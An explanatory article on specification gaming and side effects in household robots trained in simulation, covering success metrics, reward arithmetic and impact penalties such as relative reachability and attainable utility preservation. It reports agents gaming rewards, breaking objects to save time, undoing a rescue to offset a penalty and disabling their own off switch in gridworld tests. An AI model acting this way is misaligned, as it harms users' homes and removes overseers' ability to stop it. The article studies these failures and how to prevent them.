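# Specification gaming and side effects in household robots trained in simulation

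## How household robots are trained and scored in simulation

Household robots do chores such as loading a dishwasher or folding laundry. Developers train and test much of the software for these robots in simulation, using computer models of furnished rooms. They usually score the software by whether the robot finished its task, so breaking something along the way doesn't change the score.

*Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated one-armed robot trained to carry objects around a kitchen. In one attempt, it moved a silver pot from the stove to the dining table as instructed, but its arm and body pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the countertop, and it then pushed the coffee maker across the kitchen. This attempt counts as a success, the same as one in which the robot touches nothing else, because the test for success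 covers only where the pot ends up.

### Simulators, episodes and success conditions

A household simulator is a program that models a virtual home and computes, at each step, what the robot's cameras would show and how objects move when the robot acts. An episode is one attempt at one task. It starts from a set arrangement of the room and ends when the robot stops or reaches the time limit, which was 200 steps in the kitchen experiments. The policy is the learned program that selects the robot's next action based on what it senses. In the kitchen experiments, the policy received a depth image (the distance to each visible point) and the position of its goal, and it selected a small movement of the base or arm.

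The reward and the success condition are easy to confuse. The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each step during training, and it can include credit for partial progress, such as picking up the pot. The success condition is the simulator's automatic yes-or-no test of whether the task is done.

Success conditions can cover more than the position of one pot and still leave out most of the room. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing policies) that covers 1,000 household activities. One of its kitchen tasks has four conditions, which are that each of three appliances is inside a cabinet and that the cabinet is closed. In one run the paper describes, the robot put all three away but left the cabinet open, and received a partial score of 0.75. It had also dropped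 one of the appliances, but this did not lower its score because the benchmark checks only the final state of the objects named in the goal. A robot that drops the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables likewise loses no points.

Researchers accept these limits because simulation is fast and cheap. Ni and colleagues trained their main policies for 45 million steps each. At one step per second, a real robot would need about seventeen months of nonstop running to do the same. A simulator can also run many copies of a room at once and put every object back in its place between episodes. Rasouli and colleagues add that tests on real robots are hard to repeat exactly, but simulated results can also be hard to reproduce. When they reran the winning policy of a 2025 BEHAVIOR-1K competition, its scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%.

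The remaining advantage of simulation is that nothing real breaks, but this also causes problems. Ni and colleagues write that "there is no inherent cost in breaking virtual objects", and designers often simplify collisions or leave them out to save computing time.

### How the robots learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The policy begins by acting more or less at random, and after each batch of episodes the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually a discounted sum,

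$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Ni and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and finishing early pays. If no part of $r_t$ drops when the toaster falls, then two episodes that differ only in the fate of the toaster have the same total, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one to the other.

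Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, usually by people who steer the robot remotely. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes this approach. The company, which makes a humanoid home robot called NEO, trained its model on remotely steered and autonomous episodes gathered partly in its offices and its employees' homes. Imitation involves no reward that a policy could exploit, but the policy also copies the operators' careless movements, and somebody has to sort the good recordings from the bad. 1X uses only successful episodes to train the robot's movements, though failed ones help train side tasks, such as locating the robot's hands in the image. If "successful" means only that the robot delivered a cup, a recording in which the operator also knocks over a vase would count as a good one.

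A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most developers start by training the model on demonstrations. Some then add reinforcement learning, as Physical Intelligence did in *π\*0.6* (2025) by letting real robots practise while human experts stepped in with corrections. The company's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) explains the reason for this added step: picking up a screwdriver is fairly easy, but aligning it quickly with a tiny screw is difficult to learn from demonstrations alone.

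Current household robots mostly learn their chores by imitation and their balance by reinforcement learning. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe the common humanoid design as a stack in which a vision-language model at the top interprets the request, a VLA model below it issues commands, and a fast controller at the bottom moves the body. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained its bottom layer to reproduce recorded human motion, entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments. 1X also uses reinforcement learning for walking. To teach chores, companies collect recordings of people. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which more than 44,000 people a week contribute data, much of it video of everyday tasks.

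Huh and colleagues, by contrast, replace the VLA model with a general-purpose vision-language model that calls on a library of ready-made skills, and 1X's *Latest AI Updates* describes a video-prediction model as the "cognitive core" of NEO since January 2026. People also still guide much of the work robots do in homes. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that NEO does only basic chores alone and that company staff steer it through the rest. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reports that human operators guide the start-up's eight cleaning robots in real time.

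For chores, then, simulation matters at least as much for testing policies as for training them. The practice of scoring only completion carries over to real homes. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) gives a 99.1% success rate over 785 attempts at folding laundry, counting an attempt as a success if the robot folded and stacked the garment by itself. A separate quality rating deducts stars only for flaws in the fold or the stack. Figure's September 2026 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes had a 56% success rate, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that success required completing the whole task. Both rates are company figures, and neither shows in how many episodes the robot finished the chore and damaged something.

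### Side effects, disturbance and specification gaming

A side effect is a change to the home, its contents or the robot that the task did not require and the user would not want. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robot that sweeps the salt shaker off the counter and another that tilts a cup so far that the drink would spill. Tilting a bottle is a fault when the robot carries it across the room, but *SafeVLA-Bench* does not count it when the robot puts the bottle in a wine rack, because that task requires the tilt.

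A disturbance is a measurable kind of side effect in which the robot moves an object that is not part of the task. Ni and colleagues add up how far every object except the target is from its starting place when the episode ends, and they count a disturbance if the total exceeds about one centimetre. A robot causes a disturbance if it shoves the dining chairs aside while carrying an apple, as Ni and colleagues show on video, but not if it moves a chair and then puts it back. Bumping into a wall does not count either, even if it marks the paint, because the wall does not move. Dropping the apple is a side effect but not a disturbance, because the apple is the target.

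Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. When Ni and colleagues penalized their robot for disturbance from the start of training, most policies learned to pick up the target, collect the pick-up bonus and end the episode a few steps later. In a home, such a robot would lift a mug and then stop permanently. This behaviour only partly fits the definition, because delivering the target without disturbance would have earned more reward. Ni and colleagues call it a poor local optimum, meaning that training got stuck there.

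The coffee maker case is harder to classify. The robot met the success condition in a way nobody wanted, but the push may have earned no reward. The push might have been a useful shortcut, or the robot might not have detected the coffee maker.

### Four ways to count the same run

Consider an invented run of 100 episodes in which the robot has to bring a mug to the table.

| | No scored side effect | Scored side effect | Total |
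|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Mug not on the table | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The success rate, 80%, is the share of all episodes that meet the success condition, whatever else happened. The safety rate, 58%, is the share of all episodes without a scored side effect, whether or not the mug arrived. The safe success rate, 50%, is the share of all episodes that succeed without a scored side effect. The 30 episodes in which the mug arrived but a scored side effect occurred are unsafe successes. They make up 30% of all episodes but 37.5% of the successful ones. Fan and colleagues use both denominators, so it helps to check which one a percentage refers to.

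The success rate and the safety rate alone don't determine the safe success rate. With a success rate of 80% and a safety rate of 58%, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 38%, if every failed episode was harmless, to 58%, if every failed episode did damage. The safety rate is also a poor guide by itself, because a robot that never moves scores 100%.

All of these figures except the success rate depend on what the benchmark counts. Fan and colleagues set their limit for moving a bystander object at 5 millimetres, while Ni and colleagues set theirs at one centimetre. If the robot nudges a bowl by 7 millimetres, the episode is clean under the second limit but not the first. Neither measure covers spilled liquid or burns.

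### The claim and two doubts about it

The strongest form of the claim is that scoring by task success produces side effects as well as overlooking them. A developer who trains a policy on a task reward, and then chooses among policies by success rate, never separates deliveries that cause damage from those that don't. More training towards the same score will not remove the damage, and it may add some, because a path through the furniture is often shorter. Ni and colleagues point out that a popular measure, which weights success by path length, may even encourage collisions. Their own improved policy succeeded in 83% of test episodes, but did so without disturbance in only 36%. On this view, the harm appears only after sim-to-real transfer, when the policy runs on a physical robot around real crockery.

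The damage may reflect clumsiness rather than gaming. Ni and colleagues found that their robots hit things partly because the arm could not turn freely and the camera could not tilt to show what was in the way. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the winning BEHAVIOR-1K policy. Its collisions were almost always with objects it was not handling at the time, which they attributed to poor awareness of obstacles. In tests by Fan and colleagues, an older VLA model called OpenVLA-7B broke a safety rule in 22.6% of its tabletop episodes, and it also failed the task in slightly more than half of those episodes. That looks more like a lack of skill than a shortcut to a higher score.

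If clumsiness causes the damage, the damage should fall as policies become more capable, even if the reward stays the same. If the reward is the cause, changing it should reduce the damage even with the same arm and camera. Both can be true, since a policy trained without a penalty for collisions is less likely to learn where the obstacles are. A policy that learned by imitation has no reward, so the cause may instead be the demonstrations or the score the developer used to choose the policy. A flaw in the simulator could also be the cause. For example, a robot might learn to reach through a cabinet door because the program does not treat the door as solid. The developer would then need to repair the simulator, whereas a clumsy robot needs better hardware or more practice. Neither remedy helps if the reward is at fault.

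The other doubt is that real robots have protections which a simulated policy lacks. Conventional motion planning can guarantee a collision-free path, although, as Ni and colleagues note, it requires the locations of the obstacles, which a robot that sees only through its own camera often lacks. A run-time filter can check a proposed movement before the robot makes it and substitute a safer one. NEO has a soft body and weighs 30 kilograms, SMARTmania reports, and 1X blocks it from cooking and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. If such measures work, a count of toppled objects in simulation overstates the harm to a real home. However, a soft arm that is less dangerous to people can still push a coffee maker off a counter, and the remote experts join only the sessions that an owner has scheduled, so they do not supervise the chores that the robot does alone.

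## Why a reward for task success alone leads to side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the main argument for attributing side effects to the reward rather than to the robot's clumsiness. It describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

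A reward that omits the vase makes the robot indifferent to it, so the robot would break some vases by chance. The damage becomes systematic when the route through the vase is shorter and the reward favours speed, because the robot then gets more reward for taking that route and training makes it more likely to do so. Amodei and colleagues warn that a robot might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

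*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that fit this account. Agents (programs that choose actions) were trained on gridworlds, small boards where the agent moves one square at a time. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one. On one board, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per step, and with no penalty for side effects it scored 0. On another board, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a diner. There was no penalty for steps, and the agent needed the same number whether or not it took the dish off the belt. It scored 0.8, so it left the dish alone most of the time. The boards differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the agent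 did consistent harm only where harm saved time. *Parenting* (2019) describes the same outcome on a similar board when the reward depends only on speed.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, though not in every case, because the room may already reflect what people want, and a disruption moves it away from that state.

### A glass on the shortest route

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug to a table. The direct route takes 16 steps and passes a glass near the edge of the counter, which the robot breaks on 20% of trips. A detour takes 24 steps and never touches the glass. The robot earns 10 on arrival, with a discount of 0.99 per step. These numbers are invented, but the discount is the one Ni and colleagues used in their kitchen experiments. The two routes are worth

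$$10\times0.99^{16}\approx 8.51 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times0.99^{24}\approx 7.86.$$

The direct route is worth about 0.66 more than the detour. If the developer subtracts a penalty $c$ for a broken glass, the direct route is worth $8.51-0.2c$ on average, and the robot takes the detour only if $c$ exceeds $0.66/0.2$, or about 3.3. This threshold assumes that the penalty is subtracted at the start of the trip. If the simulator subtracts it at step 8, when the glass falls, the threshold is about 3.6.

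A small penalty therefore doesn't change which route the robot takes. With $c=1$ the direct route is still worth 8.31, and a developer who tried this might wrongly conclude that the robot can't avoid the glass. The penalty must be larger if accidents are rarer. If the robot broke the glass on only 5% of trips, the penalty would have to exceed 13, which is more than the reward for the whole delivery. Without the discount, both routes would be worth 10 before the penalty, so any penalty would be enough.

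The same bias appears in a common way of scoring finished policies, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. A policy that always takes the direct route scores 1. One that always takes the detour scores $16/24$, or 0.67, even though it delivers every mug and breaks nothing. The direct policy could fail to deliver 30% of its mugs and still score higher, at 0.70. If a developer computed $\ell_i$ as the shortest path that avoids the glass, both policies would score 1. This would remove the bias against the detour, but it wouldn't give the careful policy a higher score.

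Developers may also use SPL to choose among policies trained by imitation, which can favor faster policies even though the training uses no reward.

### A general proof and its conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a broader version of the argument. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, which in a kitchen might include how promptly the mug arrives, how many glasses are whole and how clean the floor is. The person's utility $U(s)$ in state $s$ rises with every attribute. The robot maximises a proxy that includes fewer than $L$ of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. The possible states are those where $C(s)\le 0$. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so when $C(s)=0$ the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

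Their theorem is that maximising any such proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any level $u$ one cares to name, provided that:

- for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, where "enough" depends on $u$ and on the proxy;
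- the robot keeps going until the proxy reaches its maximum or, if it has none, grows without limit, and nobody changes the proxy in the meantime.

The proof starts from the state that the proxy ranks highest among all states with utility of at least $u$. Lowering an omitted attribute leaves the proxy unchanged and makes it possible to raise an included one, which increases the proxy. Since the starting state had the highest proxy value of any state with utility of at least $u$, the new state must have utility below $u$. The second condition ensures that the omitted attribute can still be lowered.

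The first condition holds, for example, if the utility added by each further unit of an attribute, divided by the capacity that unit uses, falls towards zero. (The proof also requires $U$ and $C$ to be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the slope of $C$ to stay above some positive number.) In the paper's example of a content recommender with four attributes, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy contains. So some training on an incomplete reward can help the user before further training does harm.

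The theorem fits a household robot only partly. A kitchen has a limited number of glasses, so the possible loss is limited too. How large it can get depends on what is on the counter, since a knocked-over candle can do far more harm than a cup. The theorem also depends on the assumption that sacrificing anything the proxy reward omits lets the robot earn more of that reward. This is true of a glass on the direct route but not of a vase in another room, so the theorem gives no reason to expect damage that gains the robot nothing. It also doesn't predict how often the robot will break things.

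*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This definition applies even if the proxy is not optimised indefinitely. The reward for delivering the mug is hackable if the true reward subtracts more than 3.3 for a broken glass, because switching from the detour to the direct route then raises the proxy from 7.86 to 8.51 but makes the user worse off.

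### Three causes of a broken glass

A robot may break a glass because its reward didn't account for the glass, because its policy exploited a simulator flaw such as a cabinet door that isn't solid, or because the robot couldn't avoid the glass. A recording of the broken glass doesn't show which of these was the cause.

A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and retraining or rerunning the policy.

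| Cause | Change | Result if this is the cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward omits the glass | Add a cost above the threshold and keep the same robot and rooms | The robot takes the detour and still delivers | A different reward |
| The policy exploits a simulator flaw | Make the door solid, or run the policy in a second simulator | Successes that relied on the flaw disappear | A repaired simulator |
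| The robot is unable to avoid the glass | Keep the cost, and add exact object positions, a freer arm or more practice | Breakage falls only after this change | Better hardware, sensing or training |

The penalty for breaking the glass has to stay in place during the last test, because without it a robot with better sensors may only cut the corner more precisely. The first test can also be misleading. A robot that can't avoid the glass may respond to the penalty by refusing the task, which lowers breakage without showing that it could have taken the detour. The developer therefore has to look at deliveries and breakage together. The tests may also reveal more than one cause.

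Whether these cases count as specification gaming depends on the definition. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reaching through the door is the clearest case, because the simulator records a success that no real robot could repeat.

It is less clear whether breaking the glass, which the reward omitted, counts as specification gaming. If the designer intended only that the mug reach the table, the robot achieved the intended outcome and the broken glass was a side effect. If the designer also intended the kitchen to stay undamaged, the robot failed to achieve the intended outcome, and its behaviour is specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects and reward hacking as separate ways of getting the objective wrong, and reserve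 "reward hacking" for an "easy" solution that perverts the designer's intent. Calling the behaviour specification gaming seems reasonable when the robot saved time by breaking the glass, since the damage was then part of how it earned its reward.

Accidental damage from clumsiness shouldn't count as specification gaming, although the wording could cover it. A robot that knocks over a glass while delivering a mug gets no reward for knocking it over. Calling this gaming would lead the developer to change the reward when the problem is in the arm.

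### Why listing forbidden effects is not enough

The obvious remedy is to list what the robot must not do. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, showed how a planning program could obey such a list. Their "dont-disturb" rule forbids any action that makes a given condition, such as "the glass is whole", false if it was true at the start. A weaker rule, "restore", lets the robot violate a condition while it works as long as it puts things right by the end, for example by closing the drawers it opened. "Dont-disturb" rules take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over "restore" rules.

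Before adding an action to its plan, the program compares each effect of the action with each rule. If an effect would break a rule, the program can arrange the circumstances so that the effect doesn't occur, make some other condition true so that the effect no longer breaks the rule, or reject the action. In one example, a program has to free disk space under a rule against deleting files that have no backup, so it can back up a file before deleting it.

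The method needs complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, a description of everything each action changes, actions with fully predictable effects, and a world in which nothing else causes change. A robot that sees a kitchen through one camera rarely meets any of these conditions. Tidying up can also fail because the program plans the task first and the cleaning second, so it may choose an action that makes a permanent mess when another action would have made none.

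Listing every side effect to penalize is also difficult. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot might short out electrical sockets or damage walls, as well as break vases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls explicit lists labour-intensive and brittle. A rule about drinking glasses doesn't protect a glass oven door. Users also disagree about what counts as harm.

Strict rules also block wanted changes. A ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette the user wants, because the robot has to break eggs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that hand-written penalties can be enough in a narrow set of environments. A short list works well for a few known hazards, as with 1X's block on cooking, but homes contain too many other things for a list to cover.

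### Penalising change in general

The alternative is to penalise any change the robot makes, without naming particular objects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason to try this. If the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it found it, and the proxy matches the person's utility for the attributes it includes, then any gain in the proxy is a gain for the person. They add that this is hard to achieve when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

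In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'$ is a baseline state to compare with, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through a vase but not the reward for an omelette. The developer has to choose both a baseline and a measure of deviation, and a poor choice of either creates new bad behaviour.

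#### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the room as the robot found it, but this gives the robot a reason to prevent changes made by other people. On the sushi board, the unpenalised agent mostly left the dish alone, but with this baseline both of the main penalties described below made the agent take the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it. In a home, such a robot might take a slice of toast off its owner's plate. Ni and colleagues also measure disturbance against the starting room, but this causes no such problem in a simulated kitchen where only the robot moves things.

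The penalty can instead compare the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing all along. This removes the motive to interfere, but it leads to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. On another board, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

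*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which avoids both faults. It compares each action with doing nothing for that step only, so the agent is penalized once for each change and never for doing nothing. By itself, this baseline misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Fixing this requires a model of the room good enough to simulate and compare two outcomes, one where the agent acts and then stays still, and one where it stays still from the start.

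Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. The same problem arises when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

Inaction can also serve as a standard of value, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes from a standard of change. The standard of value is lenient. In the mug example, the direct route is better than doing nothing until the harm from a broken glass reaches about 43, although the detour is already better than the direct route at 3.3.

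#### Relative reachability

A crude measure of deviation is whether the robot could still return the room to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

$$d(x;b)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{0,\;R(b\to z_i)-R(x\to z_i)\}$$

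Here $x$ is the actual state, $b$ is the baseline state, and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the possible states. $R(x\to z)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $z$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. Pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, and the penalised agent took the longer, safer path.

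The formula has the odd effect of penalizing the robot less for each additional object it breaks. Suppose a room has three glasses, each whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. Breaking the first glass makes four of the eight unreachable and adds a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and the third 0.125. The formula also counts all states equally, so breaking an heirloom carries the same penalty as breaking a jam jar. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The exact measure compares every pair of states, which they say is not tractable beyond gridworlds.

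#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure deviation by what the robot could still achieve if someone gave it other goals. The developer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For each one, the agent learns $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it could collect under that function if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty and the resulting reward are

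$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\text{Scale}(s)$ is usually the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, which keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If one auxiliary goal were to brew coffee, pushing the coffee maker off the counter would lower its $Q$ value sharply.

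The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the user wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. They tested the method on five small boards, each with one thing the agent had to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a worker. The full method, with a perfect model of the board, passed all five tests. An agent with no penalty failed the first three, and a version without a model failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch comes later.

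The penalty covers gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. When they changed the method to count only losses, the agent failed the off-switch test. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains as well discourages useful changes more than penalizing losses alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes. This reduces the penalty on helpful changes but gives up the protection that the off-switch test checks.

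### Inferring preferences from the state of the room

A general penalty for side effects applies whether or not the user wants them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, on a board with a toy train that stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery. The user wanted the train to keep running, but the task reward covered only reaching a door. The relative reachability penalty counted using a battery as damage, so the agent didn't replace the train's battery and the train stopped.

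Their alternative starts from the observation that people have already arranged the rooms they live in. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still whole, the people who walked past it probably cared about it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases:

$$r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top}f(s)$$

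It then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed room $s_0$ most likely, summing over every sequence of past actions $\tau$ that could have led to it:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\ln\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

The algorithm models the person as nearly always picking the best action when it is much better than the others, and otherwise acting almost at random. The robot then maximises a combination of the inferred reward and the task reward.

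On the test boards, this robot walked around a vase that the task reward omitted, avoided stepping on the toy train when that would have broken it, and delivered the battery. From a missing battery and a running train, the algorithm inferred that the person liked the train but also, wrongly, that they disliked batteries. The robot also broke a vase far from any route the person would have taken. The person could not have broken that vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that they cared about it. When the researchers made the algorithm uncertain about where the person had started, the robot spared that vase too.

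Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with other people's actions because it relies on the room's starting state. The toy train is partial evidence against this, since the algorithm gave no weight to the train's position and did not stop the train. The evidence is only partial because a train on a fixed track is much easier to predict than a family in a kitchen.

The method also needs hand-written features and a full model of how the room changes. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned components in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. Their algorithm reproduced a specific skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state. That state was chosen to display the skill, which makes the problem easier than working out which things in a kitchen matter to its owner.

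### Setting the weight of the penalty

All of these methods need a number that weighs the penalty or the inferred preferences against the task, and the published results depend on choosing that number well. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer wanted. A developer with such a measure could have used it as the reward, so these results show what a well-tuned penalty can do, not what a developer would get in a new home.

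Side effects return if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too low, and the robot stops working if it is too high. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so the final step earned $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished the task. They suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is easy on a board, but it has to be repeated for a robot that meets new rooms and chores.

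Two papers from 2026 address this balance. *RLVP* reports that training with a penalty but no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every repetition, which it calls the inaction trap. Its most reliable method kept the outcome reward as the main signal, rewarded correct actions as well as penalizing wrong ones, and started from demonstrations that followed the rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility preservation but replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that adjusts while the system runs, and it gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also lets the developer replace the $Q$ values with any other scoring function. The guarantee then depends on that function, so if the function doesn't register a cracked glass, the calibration won't account for it.

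## What household simulators compute and what they leave out

A penalty for side effects can cover only what the simulator computes. Household simulators compute a lot about collisions, but the tasks built on them mostly don't use this information.

### One collision, from contact to reset

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated apartment in which a wheeled robot with one arm tidies up, unpacks groceries and sets the table. Suppose the robot reaches for a bowl on the counter and its forearm hits a mug of hot coffee.

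Habitat 2.0 doesn't simulate liquids such as coffee, so nothing in it can spill or scald. To save computing time, it also assumes that only gravity and the robot exert forces. This rules out people and pets that move on their own, so there is nobody for the robot to hurt.

The program then checks whether the arm touches the mug, using simpler shapes than the ones the robot's camera shows. A user can choose a shape as crude as a box around the whole object. Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, rebuilt the same apartment in another simulator and had to add handles to the fridge and kitchen drawers because the original handles were visible but missing from the shapes used for collisions.

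Once the program registers a contact, its physics engine uses the mug's mass, friction and bounciness to calculate how the mug moves. The engine treats the mug as a rigid body, which by definition keeps its shape, so the mug can slide off the counter and hit the floor but can't chip. The robot is also made of rigid parts, so the collision doesn't scratch it and its joints don't wear.

The program then scores the episode as a success if every target object ended up within 15 cm of its goal. The mug isn't a target, so its fall doesn't affect the score, even though the program has its exact position in memory. The one exception is that an episode fails if the contact force on the robot adds up to more than 5,000 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). Knocking one mug to the floor is unlikely to come close to that limit.

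Finally, the program resets the room from stored copies, and the cost of cleaning up disappears too.

The simulator doesn't model spills, burns, injuries, breakage or wear. It does model the mug's fall and the force of the blow, but the scoring leaves them out. A developer can score the fall by comparing the mug's position before and after, as Ni and colleagues did in their kitchens. Scoring breakage requires new software, such as the DamageSim add-on that Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) present in *OopsieVerse*.

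A quantity that a simulator models can sometimes stand in for one it leaves out. Fan and colleagues treat a tilt of more than 15 degrees while the robot carries an object as a sign that a drink would spill, even though the cup is empty. They found no substitute for heat or closeness to people, which would need signals that their two benchmarks don't supply.

### Why designers leave these costs out

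Ni and colleagues point out that robot tasks commonly ignored collisions even where the simulator could detect them. One reason they give is computing time. Ehsani, Han and colleagues (2021), in *ManipulaTHOR*, added an arm to the robots in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. On the same machine, training ran at about 800 frames per second for a robot that only drove around with rudimentary collision checks, and at 300 for one with an arm and accurate collisions. Ehsani, Han and colleagues estimate that the slower speed allows 20 million training steps a day. At that rate, the 45 million steps that Ni and colleagues used would take more than two days.

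Habitat 2.0 slows down in the same way. On one graphics processor, it ran 8,186 steps per second while the robot moved about in the middle of the living room, but only 1,660 while the robot handled things near the fridge. Szot and colleagues say they put speed ahead of breadth.

Saving computing time is a good reason not to measure contact forces accurately, but a poor reason to ignore objects that the robot has moved, because the simulator already tracks where they are.

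Comparability probably matters more there, because researchers judge a new policy against published success rates, and a stricter success condition makes the old rates useless for comparison. Fan and colleagues therefore left their benchmarks' success conditions unchanged and reported safety separately. They note that LIBERO-Safety includes safety in its definition of success, so its rates differ from those of LIBERO, the tabletop benchmark it builds on.

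Better physics can also make results harder to compare across simulator versions. When Ni and colleagues reran the original ManipulaTHOR policy in a newer and more accurate version of AI2-THOR, its success rate barely changed, from 62.1% to 61.7%, but its rate of success without disturbance fell from 32.7% to 29.8%. They had also changed a training setting, so the new physics may not account for the whole difference.

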